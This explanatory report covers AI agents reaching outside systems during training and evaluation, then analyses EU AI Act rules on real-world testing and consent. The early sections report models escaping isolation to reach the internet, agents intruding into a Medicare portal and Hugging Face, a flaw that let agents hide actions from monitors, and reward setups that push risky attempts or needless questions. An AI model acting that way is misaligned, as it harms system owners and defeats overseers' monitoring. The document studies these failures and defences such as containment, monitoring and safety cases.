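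A policy written for human testers is also a poor fit for autonomous agents. A person can read the policy before starting, but an agent may enter a system partway through an unrelated task. A limit that is sensible for one tester may also be useless against 1,200 agents that share their findings. An owner willing to admit agents should therefore say so in the policy and set a combined limit for all of a developer's agents. The policy should also require the developer to identify its agents and provide a phone number that reaches, at any hour, someone who can stop them. If a policy does not mention agents, it is safer to assume that the owner has not agreed to them, just as the federated-learning field in the mobile-network standard defaults to FALSE.

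### The training run of 20 September

The September incident did happen during RL training. A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Press Trust of India reported that the model had queried an outside chatbot. If so, the chatbot's owner probably lost almost nothing, because public chatbots are meant to answer strangers. But OpenAI had meant to keep the model off the internet and failed, two months after the Hugging Face incident.

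OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training of its most capable models, its second pause in two months. In August, it had announced a two-week break in RL training for its latest models intended for release, and had kept its largest planned RL run on hold. The September pause also covered internal use of the models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days.

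During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their isolated computers and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. Such tests are useful, but an agent that gets out and keeps going can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. The tests therefore need either a barrier that the agents are not trying to break or a person ready to disconnect the agents.

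### Keeping agents away from outsiders

The most direct remedy is to keep agents off the internet during training, because an agent that cannot reach outsiders' systems does not need their permission. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the responsible approach for now is to train frontier models, the most capable ones, without live internet access. The company runs them inside several layers of isolation and cuts the whole cluster of computers off from the internet.

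OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes this as building an offline world. For the Medicare task, a saved copy of the public statistics would have been enough. The drawback is that an offline world differs from the real one, as a simulated mobile network differs from a real network, and the difference may show only after release, when customers are using the model.

Isolation can fail, so agents also need to be monitored. OpenAI had software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on the July evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

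On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym evaluation. The on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this and other signals that the company missed. Under the new rules, responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This protects outsiders better than a rule that requires proof of danger before a pause.

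OpenAI is also changing what it rewards. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among them. If a task earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a risky attempt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success has a higher expected reward than giving up. OpenAI's new graders give credit for stopping safely or reporting that a task is broken. That credit has to depend on the task being impossible, or the model may learn to give up on difficult work, much as Composer learned to ask needless questions.

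### Telling the owner

Telling a system's owner about an intrusion afterwards does not replace consent, but it lets the owner close the flaw, replace stolen credentials and check for damage. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will disclose cases in which its models behave in unintended ways. An Australian official, citing news reports, gave the deadlines as six business days for incidents that are ready for disclosure and 12 business days for those that need a minor investigation. If the 12 days had started when OpenAI documented the Medicare intrusion, they would have ended on 28 August, almost two weeks before the agency heard about it.

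The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI's senior safety staff decide which cases need further investigation. It also covers disclosure to the public, but the owner of an affected system needs to know sooner and in more detail. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had learned to inform people even when it has only partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That is the better rule, because a short call on 12 August could have got the portal taken offline a month earlier, even if OpenAI did not yet understand why the agent acted as it did.

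By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day on computing to search about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents. Most of these organisations presumably did not know that an agent had reached their systems, so they depended on OpenAI to keep records, search them and report what it found.

At the time of the October hearing, the Australian government was considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. A taskforce was also examining whether the Medicare intrusion had broken the law, and the government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. A reporting law would need to define an incident broadly. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the European code of practice OpenAI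 signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the flooded wiki fits neither category well.

### A safety case before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying the idea earlier, by requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings hard-to-predict behaviour.

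The main claim about outsiders in such a case might be that no agent in the run will act on a system whose owner has not agreed. Two further claims could support it, that the agents cannot reach the internet and that staff will stop any that do before they cause harm. The developer then has to back each with evidence, such as attempted escapes and tests of the monitoring software on records of past incidents.

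Isolation and monitoring can each look sound and still let an agent escape unnoticed. Suppose the isolation fails in one run in 10,000 and the monitor misses one escape in 100. If the failures are independent, an agent escapes unnoticed in one run in a million, or 1,000 times in every billion runs. OpenAI's review of past activity covered billions of runs. If the flaw that lets an agent out also hides it from the monitor, the number rises to 100,000 per billion.

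In October, METR and Redwood Research reported a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI replied that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. A safety case that relies on monitoring should include outside checks of that monitoring.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes proposals including alerts that automatically pause a run and records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter afterwards. Such records would also help the owner of an affected system, who otherwise has to accept the developer's account of what the agent accessed or changed.

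The September guidelines cover only RL training. According to OpenAI, the agents that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were under evaluation, so a safety case for training alone would not have covered either intrusion. OpenAI's November statement is broader. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release, and it describes containment for both testing and training.

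OpenAI still decides whether its own argument is good enough. Its Safety Advisory Group, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, may review the decisions. Even if these reviewers are careful and competent, they are accepting a risk on behalf of people who do not know about the run. An outside reviewer with the power to refuse would better represent a hospital or a wiki owner, because that reviewer would lose nothing if the next model were delayed.

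## The EU rules on testing AI in real-world conditions

European law already lets an outside reviewer refuse some live tests before they start. Under Article 60 of the EU's AI Act, a company that wants to test a high-risk AI system in real-world conditions needs approval from a national authority. Under Article 61, it also needs the informed consent of the people who take part. The legal category "high-risk" covers AI for purposes that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

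The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) widened Article 60 and added a related Article 60a, but left Article 61 unchanged. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the AI Act with the changes marked.

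### Which tests the rules cover

The Act defines a real-world test as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. Its purpose must be to gather reliable data and to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider (the organisation that develops the system) can run the trial at any time before putting the system on the market or into service. A trial that meets every condition does not count as putting the system into service.

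| System | Rule | Who can permit a test |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure | Article 60 | The national market surveillance authority |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Article 60, since the Omnibus | The same authority |
| Products in Section B of Annex I, such as machinery | Article 60a | Each country, if it adopts its own framework for tests |

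Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the extended rules. The requirements for finished high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

This gap weakens Article 60 for now. Suppose an operator puts a high-risk controller into service in early 2027 and lets it learn while it runs. On one reading of the Act, this is not a test, so the operator needs neither an approved plan nor anyone's consent, and the requirements for finished systems do not apply yet. After December 2027, those requirements would apply to the controller only if its design changed significantly. It is unclear whether an RL agent that keeps learning changes its design or only its behaviour.

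For infrastructure, Annex III lists only *safety components* of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is either meant to prevent harm to people or property, or endangers them if it fails. The Omnibus added that a system used solely for non-safety purposes, such as optimising performance, does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that schedules a water company's pumps to save electricity is therefore probably high-risk if a bad schedule could leave a hospital without water, but probably not if it would only waste money.

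The list includes heating but not cooling, so it probably does not cover cooling plants like those in Luo's trials. It also does not mention video streaming or coding assistants, so services like Puffer and Cursor seem to fall outside Articles 60 and 61, regardless of their terms of service.

### What a provider has to arrange

The provider first writes a testing plan that describes the test's objectives, methods, monitoring, place, dates and population. The Commission is to specify the plan's contents in more detail. 3GPP's record of a consumer's limits has fields for area, hours and performance but none for population, so an operator could not simply submit that record as its plan.

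The authority then has 30 days to respond. If it does not, the plan counts as approved in countries whose law recognises tacit approval, so an overworked authority there could let a test go ahead without reading the plan. In other countries, the provider has to wait for an answer.

The provider also registers the test under a number unique within the EU. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 9* reproduces the list of required details, which include this number and the provider's contact details. By default, only the authorities and the Commission can see the entries, and tests on critical infrastructure follow a separate registration rule. People whose calls keep dropping will therefore usually be unable to check whether a test is the cause. The public also cannot count the tests under Article 60, and a lack of news about them would not show that none has taken place.

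A test may last as long as its objectives require, up to six months. The provider can extend it by another six months without a new approval if it notifies the market surveillance authority beforehand and explains why. Qualified people at the provider, and at any organisation that uses the system in the test, must oversee it and have the power to intervene. The market surveillance authority can make unannounced inspections, and it can change, suspend or end a test that breaks the conditions. It can also act on a serious incident that a third party reports, so a subscriber or neighbouring operator who knows about the test has a way to complain.

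Finally, people must be able to effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This is straightforward with a recruitment tool, because a recruiter can ignore its ranking and reconsider a rejected candidate. Article 60a does not apply this condition to products such as machinery, although each country's framework must still ensure a high level of protection for health and safety.

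### The deployer's agreement and the subject's consent

The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer, and a person who takes part in a test a subject. When a provider tests with a deployer, it needs permission from both:

| | Deployer's agreement | Subject's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives it | An organisation, such as a mobile operator | A natural person |
| When the provider needs it | Only if it tests together with a deployer | Always, apart from some law-enforcement tests |
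| What they must know | Everything relevant to their decision, and how to use the system | Everything relevant to their decision, including the items in Article 61 |
| What it settles | Roles and responsibilities | Willingness to take part in one particular test |
| How it ends | As the parties agree | Whenever the subject chooses |

A test has to meet both conditions, so an operator's agreement with a vendor cannot replace the consent of subscribers who are subjects. An operator that develops the controller and tests it alone is the provider. It needs no deployer's agreement, but it still needs the subjects' consent.

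Before subjects take part, the provider must give them clear and concise information about:

- the nature and objectives of the test, and any inconvenience it may cause them
- the conditions of the test, including how long they will take part
- their right to refuse and their right to withdraw
- how to ask for a decision of the system to be reversed or disregarded
- the test's registration number and a contact for questions.

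Although "inconvenience" is a mild word for losing an emergency call, a provider should still include serious risks on the consent form, because the Act defines informed consent as consent given after learning about every aspect relevant to the decision. For the power controller, the expected number of degradations is surely relevant.

The provider must date and document the consent and give the subject a copy. Consent must also be unambiguous and refer to a particular test. A clause in a phone contract allowing general changes to the service would therefore almost certainly not be enough, and neither would continued use of the phone.

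Subjects can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and they can ask for the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data. Withdrawal does not affect what the provider has already done. Read literally, this rule lets the provider keep a policy the agent learned before the subject withdrew, though the subject might argue that the model still contains their data.

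The only exception to consent is for law enforcement, when asking for consent would prevent the test. The test must then have no negative effect on the subjects, and the provider must delete their data afterwards.

### Whether a power controller is high-risk

Suppose a vendor wants to test the power controller from the earlier standing policy, which explores on 12 cells for 90 nights. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from Directive 2022/2557. If the mobile network counts as critical digital infrastructure, the next question is whether the controller is a safety component.

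A controller is a safety component if its failure endangers people, even if it has no safety function. The vendor could argue that the controller only saves electricity, but this could at most show that it has no safety function, which under the Omnibus's preamble depends on the provider's intended purpose. Failure probably endangers people if the controller can switch off the only cell serving a village, but probably not if it can move the power by only 1 decibel in cells that overlap with others. The slicing agent that Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues built is an even clearer candidate for a safety component, because two of its slices carry safety-critical vehicle traffic.

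The limits on exploration may therefore determine whether the law requires consent. This makes sense for safety and gives providers a reason to choose tight limits. But it also means a trial that only slows people's downloads for three months needs no consent under Article 61.

The Omnibus also narrows the other route to high-risk status, through product law. A product that needs outside assessment solely because of radio interference or its use of radio spectrum no longer qualifies by this route, as long as these risks do not affect health and safety. A transmitter with a built-in AI controller would often fall under this exception.

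The provider makes the first assessment. If it accepts that the controller is on the Annex III list but considers the risk insignificant, it has to document its reasons and register the system. If it decides that the controller is not a safety component, the controller is not on the list and neither duty applies, which suits the provider best but leaves an authority the least evidence to check.

Commission guidance could narrow these questions. The Act required the Commission to provide guidelines on classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions still described them as a draft while the Omnibus was awaiting publication.

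### Whether a test may include learning

Article 60 may not permit live learning even if the controller is high-risk, because it covers testing and does not mention training. The Act does mention training in its definition of a *regulatory sandbox*, a programme in which a company develops an AI system under an authority's supervision. This suggests that an agent that updates its policy during the trial belongs in a sandbox. The counter-argument is that a test may gather data, and a normal reason to gather data is to learn from them.

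A vendor could avoid the dispute by keeping the policy fixed on the live network and retraining it offline between runs, but the authority might then ask whether the plan it approved covers the new version. A sandbox would be legally safer, but countries have until 2 August 2027 to open one. Article 60 also still applies to real-world tests in a sandbox. The authority may waive the time limit and the specific condition on protecting vulnerable people, but not consent or reversibility.

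### Whether subscribers are subjects

The Act defines a subject as "a natural person who participates in testing in real-world conditions". The vendor could argue that subscribers in the 12 cells do not participate, because they only use their phones as usual. Article 61 also does not use the Act's wider term, "affected persons". On this narrow reading, only people whom the vendor recruits are subjects, and it does not need anyone else's consent.

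The law-enforcement exception supports a broader reading. It protects "subjects" who were never asked for consent, so a person can evidently be a subject without having agreed to take part. The narrow reading would also give vendors a reason to keep tests secret, because a vendor that told nobody about its test would have no subjects and need no consent.

The wider reading therefore seems more convincing for people whose phones use the 12 cells. It is less certain for people in neighbouring cells who get more interference, or for someone who cannot reach a subscriber. An authority could still prefer the narrow reading, because most uses in Annex III involve a decision about one person, such as a job applicant, whereas the controller makes a decision about a cell.

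A second operator that shares one of the cells has no say under Article 60. The operator is not a natural person, so it cannot be a subject, and it does not use the controller, so it is not a deployer, though its customers may still be subjects.

### Whether everyone in a cell can consent

If subscribers are subjects, the vendor needs each one's consent before the controller explores with their phone in the cell. This is much stricter than letting people object, which still left about four-fifths of the night for exploration in the earlier example with ten phones. With the same ten phones, the controller can explore only 35% of the time if 90% of subscribers have agreed (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and about 1/170,000 of the time if only 30% have answered and agreed.

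Consent is even harder to get from visitors, because a driver who crosses a cell at 3 a.m. cannot read and accept a form first. If each of the 12 cells has three new visitors a night, the trial will affect 3,240 visitors over 90 nights.

Changing the test may be easier than asking everyone for consent. If a mast transmits on two frequency bands, the controller could explore on one and admit only volunteers' phones to it. Volunteers could withdraw by moving to the other band, which everyone else would have to share. Service on that band might be slower at busy times, but the controller would not try out settings there.

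A private network on a factory site is another possibility, because its owner knows every phone that connects. But consent must be freely given, and employees may find it hard to refuse a test that their employer supports.

### Whether anyone can reverse a dropped emergency call

Suppose the controller lowers the power in cell 7 and a call for an ambulance drops. The operator can reverse the controller's decision within seconds by restoring the power, but can't recover the time the caller lost.

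Article 60 requires the system's decisions to be reversible but does not mention their consequences. On a literal reading, if a system cuts off power, restoring it is enough. A stricter reading, under which the consequences must also be reversible, would rule out many infrastructure tests, since some systems are safety components because their failure can cause lasting harm.

However, the reversal has to be effective, and it hardly is for a caller who has already lost the connection. When the Commission considers adding uses to the high-risk list, the Act does not allow it to count outcomes that damage health or safety as easily reversible. That rule does not govern tests, but it suggests that legislators thought reversibility involved more than changing a setting back.

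The literal reading of Article 60 is probably the better one, but an operator should not rely on it to justify risking emergency calls. The operator can stop the controller from lowering the power during an emergency call and exclude cells that provide an area's only coverage. Excluding those cells is more important, because protecting calls in progress does not help someone who could not connect.

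If the caller dies or suffers serious harm to their health, and the controller directly or indirectly caused it, the Act treats this as a serious incident. The provider has to reduce the danger immediately, or else suspend or end the test. It must also tell the authority promptly, within these limits after learning of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
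| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to a person's health | 15 days |

The provider probably does not have to report an ambulance that arrives late but still in time to save the patient. An authority could ask that the testing plan include reporting of such near misses, since they may be the only warning before a death. The provider is also liable under the ordinary liability rules for damage caused during the test.

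### For and against individual consent

The main argument for individual consent is that subscribers bear the risk while the vendor and the operator benefit. The authority has no financial interest in the result, but it does not share the subscribers' risk of losing calls, and it may have approved the plan only by not responding. A consent requirement also encourages providers to design tests that affect only volunteers, or to do more of the work in a simulator.

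Critics can reply that consent works differently on shared infrastructure. A subscriber who refuses a power trial can stop it for everyone in the cell, including people who would accept a small risk for better coverage later, whereas a patient who refuses a medical trial doesn't prevent other patients from joining. Blocking the test may not protect the person who refused either, because Article 61 applies only to tests. Once the controller is in service, it can act on that person's cell without their consent and may still be learning. From December 2027, a high-risk controller would have to meet the Act's other requirements before going into service, but a provider that could not run a live test would have less evidence of how it behaves.

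Legislators could keep individual consent for tests that providers can limit to volunteers and add an exception for tests that they cannot. The exception for law enforcement is only a partial model, because it forbids any negative effect on subjects, and a provider cannot guarantee that while an agent is exploring. An infrastructure exception would need a fixed limit on the loss in each cell, public notice before the test and an explicit decision by the authority, whose silence would not count as approval. Some people would then be included in a test they had refused to join. That seems acceptable for a 1-decibel change at night in cells with overlapping coverage, but not for a trial that could cut off a village's emergency calls.
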